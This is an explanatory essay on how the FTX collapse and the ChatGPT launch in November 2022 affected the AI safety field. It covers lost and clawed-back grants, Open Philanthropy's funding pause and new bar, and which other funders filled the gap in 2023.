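# The FTX collapse and the ChatGPT launch as a natural experiment in the growth of AI safety

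## What happened in November 2022?

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations that work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI through technical research, policy or advocacy. Two events affected the field in November 2022. On 11 November, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the field's largest donors, went bankrupt. On 30 November, the AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free, and public interest in AI rose sharply. The field kept growing in 2023 despite the lost funding, which some people take as evidence that progress in AI drives the field's growth more than philanthropy does. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how small the field was and how few people funded it.

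### The field in 2022

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the field's oldest specialised organisation, was founded in 2000, but many of the others were very young in November 2022. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center all started or scaled up in 2021.

A 2022 headcount put the number of people working on AI safety at roughly 400, with about 300 in technical research and about 100 in governance, policy and other non-technical work. The total combines estimates for each organisation with an estimate of people working outside them. The figures are full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. The count includes only work aimed at reducing existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It excludes research on biased algorithms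 or self-driving cars.

The figure is uncertain, and readers disputed the non-technical part as soon as it appeared. One went through the list and counted about 55 people where the compiler then had 93, and the compiler cut several entries in response. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, put the whole field at about 300, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. Benjamin Todd, one of its founders, counted about ten technical groups of about ten researchers each, and compared those 100 people with more than 100,000 who worked on making AI more capable. These estimates are all consistent with a field of a few hundred people, which a single large donor could noticeably enlarge or shrink.

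About 80 of the 300 technical researchers worked independently, in universities or in training programmes, rather than at the field's own organisations. Such researchers often depend on small grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in small grants, typically gave about $25,000 at a time.

The same headcount gave a growth rate of about 28% a year for technical researchers since 2000. The compiler assumed that every organisation had grown linearly from its founding to its size in 2022, so the rate does not show variation from year to year. It still suggests that the field was growing fast before FTX collapsed and ChatGPT launched.

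### Who paid for it

AI companies paid for their own safety teams. Most of the money for safety work elsewhere came from a few donors close to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available.

AI safety relied on money from effective altruism (EA) partly because it had few other sources. A nonprofit that studies how a future AI system might deceive its developers has no customers, and public research agencies had barely touched the subject. By one estimate, academic funding from outside EA came to about $1 million in a typical year. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe AI only for 2023 and 2024, and an EA grantmaker supplied $5 million of that. Effective altruists looked for large problems that few others worked on, and a possible AI catastrophe met both conditions. Many of them were also longtermists,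 who give great weight to how present actions affect the far future and therefore consider human extinction among the worst possible outcomes.

The largest of these donors was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, and in 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute. It now operates as Coefficient Giving, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) still ranks it as by far the biggest funder. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. There were also smaller funds, but they were not fully independent of the larger donors. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its money in 2022 from Open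 Philanthropy.

The same people invested in Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded with safety as its stated concern. Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried led the second, of $580 million, in April 2022.

Bankman-Fried was the newcomer in this group. At 20 he had decided to "earn to give", which meant making as much money as he could and donating it. On 28 February 2022 his FTX Foundation opened the Future Fund, which made grants to causes that affect humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought it could in principle give away $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Its areas of interest included the safe development of AI, catastrophic biological risks and economic growth. A team of four ran the fund, and its first open call drew about 1,700 applications.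 By the autumn it had committed tens of millions of dollars to AI safety.

### The month by date

The trouble began on 2 November, when the news site CoinDesk reported that about 40% of the assets of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, were in FTT, a token that FTX had issued. A fall in the price of FTT would therefore hurt Alameda, which was closely tied to FTX. Within days Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that Binance would sell its FTT, worth about $529 million. The token's price collapsed. According to the German broadcaster DW, customers asked to withdraw $6 billion from FTX in 72 hours. On 8 November Binance made a non-binding offer to buy FTX. On 9 November it dropped the offer, and FTX stopped processing withdrawals.

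On Thursday 10 November the people who ran the Future Fund resigned. The five signatories, who included Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and Will MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, wrote that they could no longer process grants. They had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business that paid for the fund, and they thought it likely that many grants already committed would go unpaid. Grantees therefore stood to lose money they had been counting on, as well as any later grants. Bankman-Fried was in no position to make up the difference himself. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that his personal wealth had fallen by nearly 94%.

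Open Philanthropy responded the same day. It had no money in FTX, but its own assets had shrunk during 2022, and it now expected many more applicants. It paused most new commitments in AI safety and neighbouring areas while it decided how far to raise its funding bar, the lowest quality of project that it would pay for. The money shock of 2022 was thus wider than FTX, because the main remaining donor had also become poorer.

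On Friday 11 November, FTX filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, the part of US law that lets a company restructure its debts under court supervision, and Sam Bankman-Fried resigned as CEO (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). Alameda and about 130 other companies in the group also filed.

On 13 November members of Nonlinear, a small AI safety nonprofit, offered modest emergency funds to stranded grantees, and on 15 November Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for support. The Future Fund had been running a prize contest for arguments that might change its views on AI. On 21 November Open Philanthropy announced that it would hold its own contest in 2023, partly so that entries already written would not be wasted.

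ChatGPT came out on Wednesday 30 November, 19 days after the bankruptcy filing. OpenAI (2022) presented it modestly, as a free "research preview" to gather users' feedback, and offered up to $500 in credits for useful reports of faulty answers. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible but wrong answers. OpenAI had built ChatGPT by taking a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022 and tuning it for conversation. Human trainers wrote sample dialogues and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model to give the kind of reply that people preferred. OpenAI had already used almost the same method on an earlier model, InstructGPT.

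Competitors were working on similar chatbots. The Decoder, in *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, pointed to Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned from human feedback, as ChatGPT did, and could also search the internet. ChatGPT differed mainly in that anyone with an account could use it, and within days millions of people did.

### Why the month resembles an experiment

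A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes one cause for some group nearly at random, so that the researcher can measure its effect. The textbook case is the physician John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies piped water into the same streets, often into neighbouring houses. The Lambeth company had moved its intake up the Thames, above the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still drew its water from the polluted stretch. Households had not picked their supplier with cholera in mind, and many did not know which one they had, so the two sets of houses differed in little apart from the water. Snow counted 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 37 per 10,000 supplied by Lambeth.

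November 2022 has some of the same features. Both events were sudden. FTX went from a worrying news story to bankruptcy in nine days, and its Future Fund was still announcing new prizes on 23 September. A few people had doubts about Bankman-Fried. Beneath the resignation statement, former Alameda employees described a bitter split at the firm in 2018, and one recipient of Future Fund money wrote that many people had privately called him dishonest, but that nobody in those conversations had expected fraud on a large scale. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview to collect feedback, which suggests it did not expect a worldwide sensation, and charities and grantmakers had even less reason to expect one.

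Nothing the AI safety field did caused either event. FTX failed because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been taking his customers' money. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison* (2024), he had channelled billions of dollars in deposits to Alameda since 2019 and spent them on investments, property, political donations and repaying Alameda's loans. A jury convicted him on seven counts, and he lost his appeal in June 2026 (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026).

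The ChatGPT launch was less clearly independent of the AI safety field. Open Philanthropy helped fund OpenAI in its early years, and the people OpenAI credits for ChatGPT include Jan Leike, one of its alignment researchers (alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend). Still, the field's growth or decline that year did not cause OpenAI to release the chatbot. A natural experiment needs this kind of independence, since otherwise changes in the field might have caused the launch instead of the other way around.

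The FTX collapse should have slowed the field's growth, because when grants are lost, organisations stop hiring and people who lived on grants take other jobs. The ChatGPT launch should have sped it up, because a surge of interest in AI brings recruits, donors and officials who had never thought about the subject. If both events had pushed the same way, growth in 2023 would have been little help in judging the effect of either. Even with opposite pushes, it is weak evidence of which was stronger, because both events affected the same few hundred people and there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

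### Two simple readings

People who look at the result this way tend to draw one of two conclusions. The first is that money matters little, because the field lost one of its main donors and grew anyway. On this view, a new billionaire donor would make little difference to the field's size, and losing an existing one would be less worrying.

The second conclusion is that progress in AI matters most to the field's growth. On this view, people join when AI systems become impressive enough to alarm them, and grantmakers mainly decide where the newcomers work. A donor who accepted this would spend less on persuading people that AI is dangerous and more on preparing jobs and training for the people persuaded by the next advance.

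People often make the two claims together, but the second is stronger. It ranks progress in AI above every other cause of growth, including money. Someone could instead think that neither money nor ChatGPT matters much, because the field was already growing by a quarter or more each year.

"Progress in AI" can mean a capability shock (a sudden rise in what AI systems can do) or an attention shock (a sudden rise in public, political and professional interest in AI). ChatGPT's release was certainly an attention shock but much less of a capability shock, because OpenAI had finished training the underlying model months earlier.

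## How much AI safety money was lost with FTX?

The amount lost can be a few tens of millions of dollars or half a billion, depending on what one counts. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* (2022), a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited a New York Times count of more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Of that, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, which kept the money, and about $30 million was grants for AI safety. What happened to a grant depended on when the recipient got it and how much of it was left. Some recipients had spent the money and never had to return it, others had to pay it back, and others had been promised money by the Future Fund that they never received. Many more people had been promised nothing but expected to apply for FTX money in 2023 and later.

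### What the Future Fund paid for

When the Future Fund published its first accounts in June 2022, four months after it opened, it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million, or 29% of the grants and 15% of the money. The fund had spent more on biological risks ($30 million) and effective altruism ($34 million). The boundaries between these categories were loose. For example, the fund gave $2 million to Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers publish. That grant helped the field whether or not the fund classified it as AI.

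The fund gave out its AI money in three ways. Its own staff chose one grant of about $5 million. The open call for applications produced 15 grants, also worth about $5 million, including $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work on the theory of alignment with students and collaborators. The remaining 60 grants, worth about $11 million, came from regranting.

Regranting means giving other people a budget and letting them choose the grants. The fund set aside more than $100 million for a trial that would end in the autumn, and gave each of more than 100 regrantors between $100,000 and a few million dollars to hand out. Regrantors recommended promising people or projects to the fund. The staff checked each recommendation mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors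 for the volume and quality of their grants, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund itself later supported the projects they had started. Over 50 other people had no budget but could recommend grants through a short form.

Regranting suited small grants to individuals. A regrantor might know a good student who wanted to spend a summer trying AI safety research, while the fund's small staff was unlikely to hear of that student. Of the 168 regrants made by mid-June, 110 were for less than $50,000. More than 20 went to university students, at $3,000 to $20,000 each, for summer research and study, mostly on AI safety. Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research, and Andi Peng received $42,600 for salary and computing costs. The staff thought they would not otherwise have known about most of the projects that regrantors found. The open call had disappointed them in this respect,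 because most of the applications they liked came from people already working in their areas or in the effective altruism community.

Some regrants were large too. The largest, $5 million, went to Ought, a nonprofit that was building a research assistant on top of a language model. If the fund classified that regrant as AI, the other 59 AI regrants averaged only about $100,000.

A modest sum supported a large number of people, many of them new to the field. An established institute can usually get through a year without an expected $40,000 payment, but someone who has left a job to live on that payment often can't, and may not know any other funder well enough to ask for money.

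The fund kept giving through the summer, and by September it had committed more than $160 million across all its causes. Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (updated 2025) used the fund's grants database to estimate that about $32 million went to AI safety between February and August 2022, close to the New York Times count of $30 million. McAleese warned that his estimate could be too high because the fund may never have paid some of the grants in the database. He also excluded everything after 1 August, reasoning that recipients had to return many of the later payments, but the bankruptcy also affected payments made before that date.

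### Money that recipients had to return

A clawback is a bankruptcy estate's recovery of money that the company paid out before it failed. FTX's estate consisted of its remaining assets, which its new management collected on behalf of customers and other creditors. By January 2023 that management was asking charities to return donations. AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* (2023) noted that recipients had already spent some of the money, and that the gifts were hard to add up because they had passed through so many sources and agreements.

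US law gives a bankruptcy estate two main ways to recover past payments. The first covers payments that favoured a particular creditor in the 90 days before the filing, which for FTX meant from about mid-August 2022. McAleese used a similar window. The second covers fraudulent transfers in the two years before the filing. The estate can undo a transfer if the company made it intending to cheat its creditors, or if the company was insolvent and received too little in return. Gifts are easy to challenge under this rule, even when the charity didn't know anything was wrong, because the donor receives nothing that creditors could sell. The Future Fund opened less than nine months before the bankruptcy, so every grant it paid fell within the two years.

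Congress passed a law in 1998 to protect many ordinary donations from clawbacks, but it covers only gifts by individuals, not companies. It also doesn't apply where the donor meant to defraud creditors. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued in an online discussion that Congress should extend the protection to companies and foundations. Another commenter replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, given the fraud at FTX, and that a charity at least gets some use out of a donation while the defrauded customers get nothing. A very short reach-back period would also tempt the owner of a failing company to give its money away before creditors could claim it.

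The outcome of a clawback depended largely on whether the recipient still had the money. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align advanced AI, had received a $1.25 million grant and spent little of it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC wrote that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and it set the whole sum aside. ARC could do this because other supporters were happy to replace the funding. It returned the grant in 2024, less legal and administrative costs. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, announced that it had also returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings.

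Lightcone was in a much worse position. According to Habryka, it had received about $4 million in grants and spent almost all of it on an office space and two online forums by the time FTX collapsed. It offered the estate about $700,000, which was most of what it had left. The estate rejected the offer, made no counteroffer, and sued. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024) put the claim at $4.9 million. By Habryka's account, about $1 million of that was a deposit on a property purchase, which a third party still held and which had never belonged to Lightcone.

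The suit covered six transfers made between 3 March and 3 October 2022, three of them before McAleese's cut-off. It had ended by late 2024, when Habryka wrote in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* that it had delayed his plans for a new research institute. A clawback could therefore slow an organisation for two years even when the original money had long since paid for the work the donor wanted.

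The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and trains newcomers, had received $6.5 million. In October 2023 FTX's management asked the bankruptcy court for help finding out more about those payments (PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023)).

Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the largest settlement in the wider community. Its US and UK branches together paid about $26.8 million, the full amount they had received from FTX in 2022. Habryka put the US share at $22.5 million and guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering it (*Habryka's Quick takes*). Very little of this was AI safety money in the narrow sense. Most of the US sum related to the Centre for Effective Altruism and to Longview Philanthropy, which had used FTX's money for causes such as nuclear weapons policy. About $750,000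 related to the Long-Term Future Fund.

The FTX estate recovered, sued over or asked about a total of $12 million to $13 million that Lightcone, the Center for AI Safety, ARC and the Long-Term Future Fund had received. This is roughly how much AI safety money the clawbacks put at risk. The field returned less than that, because the estate did not recover all the money it pursued.

Groups that received FTX money through an intermediary could still be asked to return it. GiveWell, a charity evaluator with no connection to AI safety, had received $1.5 million from FTX through the New Ventures Fund. The estate asked each organisation for half, less costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024 from its own unrestricted funds so that the charities it had passed the grant to would not have to pay.

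Recipients of the smallest grants mostly had less to fear. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary 2024), a court-ordered independent review of the FTX investigations, has a passage on charity that is quoted in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *FTX Examiner Report*. According to that passage, the FTX group had made over 1,200 charitable donations, and the estate had recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. Its lawyers had started with the largest donations and concluded that pursuing the smallest would cost more than it brought in. Still, the post, by someone who worked with Open Philanthropy's legal team, reports that many people with grants under $50,000 had received demand letters. For them the threat lasted until November 2024, when the two-year deadline for new suits expired. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* adds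 that the deadline did not protect anyone whom the estate had already sued or who had agreed to extend it. A commenter in New Zealand pointed out that foreign law might allow longer, but doubted that FTX's lawyers would pursue a small grant.

### Promises and expectations

The unpaid promises are harder to add up than the clawbacks because a grants database records the grants the fund approved, not the payments it made. McAleese's $32 million total sets a rough ceiling. ARC's $1.25 million and the Center for AI Safety's $6.5 million certainly arrived. If his total includes both, at most about $24 million of it went unpaid, and probably much less, since there were months for many of the spring grants to be paid. But his total leaves out grants from August to November, which were the most likely to be unpaid when the staff resigned.

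The money that people merely expected was probably larger than either. The fund's stated ceiling for 2022 was $1 billion. Its regrantors had used about $31 million of their $100 million by mid-June, and more than half had not yet made a grant. About 35% of the regranted money had gone to AI. At that rate, the unused $69 million would have brought AI safety about $24 million more. In June the staff guessed that the programme should continue in some form after the trial.

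There are reasons to discount these expectations. The fund said most of its activity was testing ways to give money away. It had found the open call slow and distracting and had no plans to run another in the following months. Above all, much of the wealth behind it was not real, because Bankman-Fried had been spending his customers' deposits. An honest FTX would have been poorer and might have given far less, so it is misleading to assume the field would have received $1 billion a year without the bankruptcy.

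But in 2022 people planned careers and organisations around money they believed was coming, and when FTX failed they had to drop those plans whether or not the belief had been sound. To see how the field would respond to a money shock, it is more useful to compare 2023 as it turned out with what people in October 2022 expected it to be.

### The Anthropic stake

FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic was the largest sum involved, and the field lost almost none of it. The estate demanded cash back from the charities, but it had no obvious ground for doing the same with Anthropic, which had given FTX shares in exchange. A company that sells shares at a fair price has given value for the money. The estate could recover something only by selling the shares.

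According to a New York Times report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024), the estate sold about two-thirds of the stake for $884 million in early 2024, after a boom in the AI industry had made the shares much more valuable. At that price the whole stake was worth about $1.3 billion. The boom helped repay FTX's customers, who were on course to get back the dollar value of their accounts, but not the gains from the later rise in the price of bitcoin.

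The collapse changed who owned part of Anthropic, but Anthropic kept its research budget. McAleese estimates that the company's safety team cost between $6 million and $32 million a year, and FTX's investment presumably kept paying for some of that after November 2022. The field did lose whatever Bankman-Fried might have donated from the shares' later gains. This loss counts as part of the expected money, and it is even more speculative than the rest because nobody in 2022 knew what the shares would be worth.

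Adding the $500 million to the grants would badly exaggerate the shock, putting the loss at more than six times what the other main funders gave to AI safety in 2023.

### The loss as a share of the field's funding

For comparison, by McAleese's figures, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $4.3 million, or roughly $80 million in total. Smaller donors would add a few million more.

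The low definition of the loss counts only grants that the Future Fund had awarded. McAleese's grants total $32 million, so the loss from those that were returned or never paid cannot exceed that amount. It was smaller, because some recipients kept their money. If recipients kept half of the total, the loss would be $16 million.

The high definition counts what the field would have received in a year if the fund had kept giving at the same pace. The $32 million covers about five months, from the fund's opening at the end of February to 1 August, or about $77 million a year. The table adds each sum to the other funders' $80 million and gives the share of the total that came, or would have come, from FTX. The last column also includes the roughly $32 million a year that McAleese thinks the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture spend on their own safety teams.

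| Definition of the loss | Sum | Share of philanthropic funding | Share including company safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: grants already made | $32 million | 29% | 22% |
| High: a full year at the same pace | $77 million | 49% | 41% |

FTX's failure removed a little under a third of the philanthropic money on the low definition, and a little under half on the high one. If the fund had reached $1 billion a year and kept giving a fifth of it to AI, roughly the share it had given by the summer, it would have provided $200 million a year, or 71% of the philanthropic money, though few people can have planned on that.

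Even the low figure of $32 million equaled about two and a half years of growth in the field's funding, which rose by about $13 million a year on average in McAleese's data. The shares in the table are approximate because Open Philanthropy often pays for several years of work in a single grant, which makes its yearly totals uneven. The comparison also uses the other funders' spending in 2023, after the collapse. Some of that money may have gone to people whom FTX would otherwise have funded, in which case the other funders' normal giving was lower, and FTX's share higher, than the table shows.

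## How far did other funders fill the gap?

The other charitable funders did not fill the gap in 2023. According to McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety in 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $7 million, the Long-Term Future Fund $5 million and FTX's Future Fund $32 million, for a total of $117 million. In 2023 the three remaining funders gave about $80 million, which was 31% less than that total and slightly less than the $85 million they had given in 2022.

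Open Philanthropy's grants fell by $27 million while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rose by $23 million, which left the three funders' combined total little changed. All these figures count grants in the year when donors announced them, but many grants pay for several years of work. The amount organisations could spend in 2023 therefore probably fell by less than 31%, and it may not have fallen at all.

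### Open Philanthropy's losses and its pause

Open Philanthropy was the only funder big enough to replace FTX alone, but its own assets had just shrunk. In its 2024 review of the previous year, it reported that its available assets fell by about half during 2022 and later regained about half of the loss, which left them about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. Much of the swing came from Meta's share price, because Moskovitz still held a lot of the stock, although he was gradually selling it to diversify.

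During the pause it announced on 10 November 2022, Open Philanthropy honoured existing commitments and still made some urgent grants, especially small ones. It dated about $12 million of AI grants to November and December 2022, though it may have agreed some of them before the pause. These included $5.16 million for the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million for ARC, the same sum that ARC had received from FTX and set aside. The pause ended around the turn of the year, so it delayed most applicants by weeks rather than months, but the higher funding bar that replaced it had a more lasting effect.

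### Setting a new bar from old grants

Open Philanthropy had never had a precise formula for its funding bar. Its grantmakers worked from general guidance on which requests to fund generously, examine carefully or reject. In *We're no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, explained how he revised that guidance.

Karnofsky and his team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, plus some that FTX-linked funders had made. They aimed to rank one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Each leader ranked their own team's grants, using rough estimates of impact and a good deal of intuition, and Karnofsky merged the lists. They split some grants into parts, because the first million dollars may do far more for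 a project than the next million.

Karnofsky could use the ranking to see which past grants any given budget would have covered. To choose a budget, he estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted to use up its longtermist money in 20 to 50 years. If the money earns 5% a year after inflation, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year uses it up in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% uses it up in 50. Spending slightly less than 5% never uses it up. The yearly budget therefore depended less on the time horizon than on the amount of capital. Karnofsky assumed longtermist causes would get 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money, compared with about 30% until then.

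He then divided the ranked grants into tiers, with the best in tier 1. Open Philanthropy would fund everything at tier 4 or better, and would fund tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. Measured in dollars, about 40% of its longtermist grantmaking over the 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% would have reached tier 5. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have met the new bar. He added that the other 45% had not been bad grants, and that the bar had risen because other funding had shrunk and the number of good applicants had grown.

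He still expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder. Under the new bar, Open Philanthropy could roughly double its spending before it was on course to run out of money in 20 years. It was saving money for the larger field it expected in a few years, when it judged it could make better grants than the weakest ones it had made in 2021 and 2022.

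Karnofsky defined the bar by comparison with particular past grants but published only percentages, not the list of grants. A commenter who worked on starting new charities asked him to release the list so that other donors could pick up good projects that Open Philanthropy had dropped. Others objected that people would read the tiers as verdicts on whole organisations, though people from Lightcone and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said they were happy to have their own tiers made public. Without the list, an applicant whom Open Philanthropy turned down in 2023 could not easily show another donor that the project had only just missed the bar.

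Karnofsky's forecast covered biosecurity and community building as well as AI. Open Philanthropy's grants for AI alone fell by 37% in 2023, and were even further below the level their earlier trend implied. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* (2022) fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021 and found growth of about $9 million a year after inflation. Extending the line gives roughly $70 million for 2022, close to what Open Philanthropy gave, and roughly $80 million for 2023, about $35 million more than it gave. Yearly totals typically missed the line by about $25 million, so a gap of $35 million is large but not extraordinary.

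### Too few grantmakers

Open Philanthropy gave a different reason for the slow year. It described its 2023 expansion in global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI, as "more about staffing than funding". It had not yet increased its grants much, but it had started a large hiring round. Over the next few years it aimed to roughly double its spending in this category while keeping its higher bar for grants, provided it found enough projects. It estimated that the pool of projects worth funding had been growing by about 50% a year, though early evidence suggested this growth was slowing.

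Ajeya Cotra, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, gave a fuller account in the autumn of 2023, when many in the field were saying that money was very tight. She was then the only person there whose main job was to fund technical research, and she had no team. A few years earlier, three people had done this work, led by Nick Beckstead, who went on to run FTX's Future Fund. All three left in 2021. Karnofsky then handled the larger grants, and a colleague handled the smaller ones alongside other duties.

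Cotra began making grants in the autumn of 2022, shortly before FTX collapsed. Until about the end of January 2023 she spent all her time on applicants who had lost FTX money, most of them university researchers. After that, she spent much of her time renewing existing grants. She held off on open calls for applications because she could not have kept up with the replies. She was also wary of funding new organisations, especially those with young founders, because such grants tended to cause complications and took longer to assess. One new colleague was due to join her in October, and on 29 September Open Philanthropy had advertised more than 20 jobs across its catastrophic risk teams.

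Cotra estimated that Open Philanthropy gave about $25 million to technical AI safety in 2022 and had given a similar sum in 2023 by mid-October. She thought it could readily double this or more with enough staff. If she was right, Open Philanthropy's technical funding did not shrink, and most of the fall was in policy and other work. But two technical grants from 2022 alone add up to about $25 million in the public grants database, which is hard to reconcile with her estimate. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) used the same database and found that Open Philanthropy's technical funding peaked in 2022. Cotra may have counted some grants in a different year, or not counted them as technical.

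The FTX collapse worsened the shortage of grantmakers. When the Future Fund closed, the field lost the judgment of the fund's regrantors as well as the money, and Open Philanthropy could not replace that judgment with a larger budget. Hiring and training grantmakers took most of a year, and in the meantime the people regrantors would have found had to turn to smaller funds.

### The smaller charitable funders

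The Survival and Flourishing Fund did the most to replace FTX's funding. Its AI safety grants rose from about $7 million in 2022 to about $30 million in 2023, and the recipients included Redwood Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI and FAR AI, a technical research group. The $23 million increase was about 70% of what the Future Fund had awarded. Nearly all of it came from Tallinn, whose fortune McAleese estimated at about $900 million.

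Five smaller grantmaking schemes also appeared in 2023, but not all of their money was new. Four of them together planned to give between $8.5 million and $9.7 million that year, not all of it for AI. The largest, Lightspeed Grants, had a first round of $5 million. Its main backer was again Tallinn, and McAleese counts Lightspeed's grants within the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $30 million. Manifund, an online platform, revived the Future Fund's idea of regranting with about $2 million. Lightspeed received about 600 applications, and the Nonlinear Network, which let people apply to many donors at once, received about 500.

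The Long-Term Future Fund, the usual source of small grants to individuals, ran short of money. It granted about $10 million in total in 2022 and $6.67 million in 2023. Its AI safety grants fell less, from about $5 million to $4.3 million, because it devoted a larger share of its money to AI. To make the fund more independent, Open Philanthropy had decided to match other people's donations, up to $3.5 million, instead of paying it directly. The fund therefore had to look for new donors while demand for its grants was high. In September 2023 its managers expected a shortfall of about $450,000 a month for the next six months.

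One manager guessed that $100 was worth as much to the fund then as $140 would be three months later. Another thought that estimate was probably too high. Many of the fund's grants were salaries for six to twelve months, and a donor asked why it did not pay researchers for three months at a time if money was so scarce. The managers answered that people on three-month grants would spend much of the time looking for other work, and that some would leave for universities or companies. They also worried that if the fund could raise only about $100,000 a month, they would have to consider scaling it down or closing it, and that it would be hard to hire a new chair without a reliable budget.

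By July, some grantmakers who had long complained of too few good projects said they were short of money. Cotra's account is consistent with this because Open Philanthropy had money but too few people to assess applications, while the Long-Term Future Fund lacked the money to fund some of the applications it was reviewing.

### Governments and companies

The largest promise of 2023 came from the UK government. On 24 April it announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a Foundation Model Taskforce to work on AI risks, international coordination and regulation. This was more than all philanthropic AI safety grants in 2022 combined, but it was unclear from the announcement how many years the money would cover. The money was also for a government body, which could hire people from the field but was of little use to a researcher who had lost a grant and wanted to keep working independently.

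Two grant schemes run by AI companies were closer to what philanthropy had been paying for. On 25 October the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group formed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced $10 million for research on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities and weaknesses. On 14 December OpenAI announced another $10 million for outside research on controlling very capable AI, open to universities, nonprofits, students and individual researchers. Little of this money can have reached researchers before the end of the year. Google had also pledged $20 million for "responsible AI", but its scope was much broader than preventing severe harm.

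McAleese estimated that the companies spend $32 million a year on their own safety teams, which is more than any charitable funder except Open Philanthropy gave in 2023. The plausible range is $19 million to $54 million. He guessed the size of each team, from 5 to 20 people at OpenAI and from 10 to 40 at Anthropic, and multiplied by twice the typical salary, which is about what an employee costs an organisation, judging by the tax returns of two nonprofits. He probably underestimated the cost of computing, on which companies spend far more than nonprofits do.

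McAleese used the same team sizes in 2023 and in his 2025 update, so his estimate cannot show whether the teams grew. The companies had more to spend, since Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Some of this money probably went to safety research, but the companies could have put nearly all of it into building more capable models.

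### Grants announced and money spent

The table brings these sums together in millions of dollars. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

| Source | Counted as | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Timing and overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Announced | about 60 (trend line) | 73 | 46 | Often multi-year, especially the largest grants |
| FTX Future Fund | Announced | 0 | 32 | 0 | Part never paid or later returned |
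| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Announced | – | 7 | 30 | 2023 includes Lightspeed Grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Announced | – | 5 | 4 | Mostly a year or less |
| National Science Foundation | Announced | – | – | 10 | Multi-year: another 10 in 2024; a quarter of the 20 comes from Open Philanthropy |
| Company grant schemes | Announced | – | – | 20 | Announced late in the year, mostly paid later |
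| UK taskforce | Announced | – | – | about 125 | Probably multi-year |
| Company safety teams | Spent (estimate) | – | 32 | 32 | One yearly estimate used for both years |

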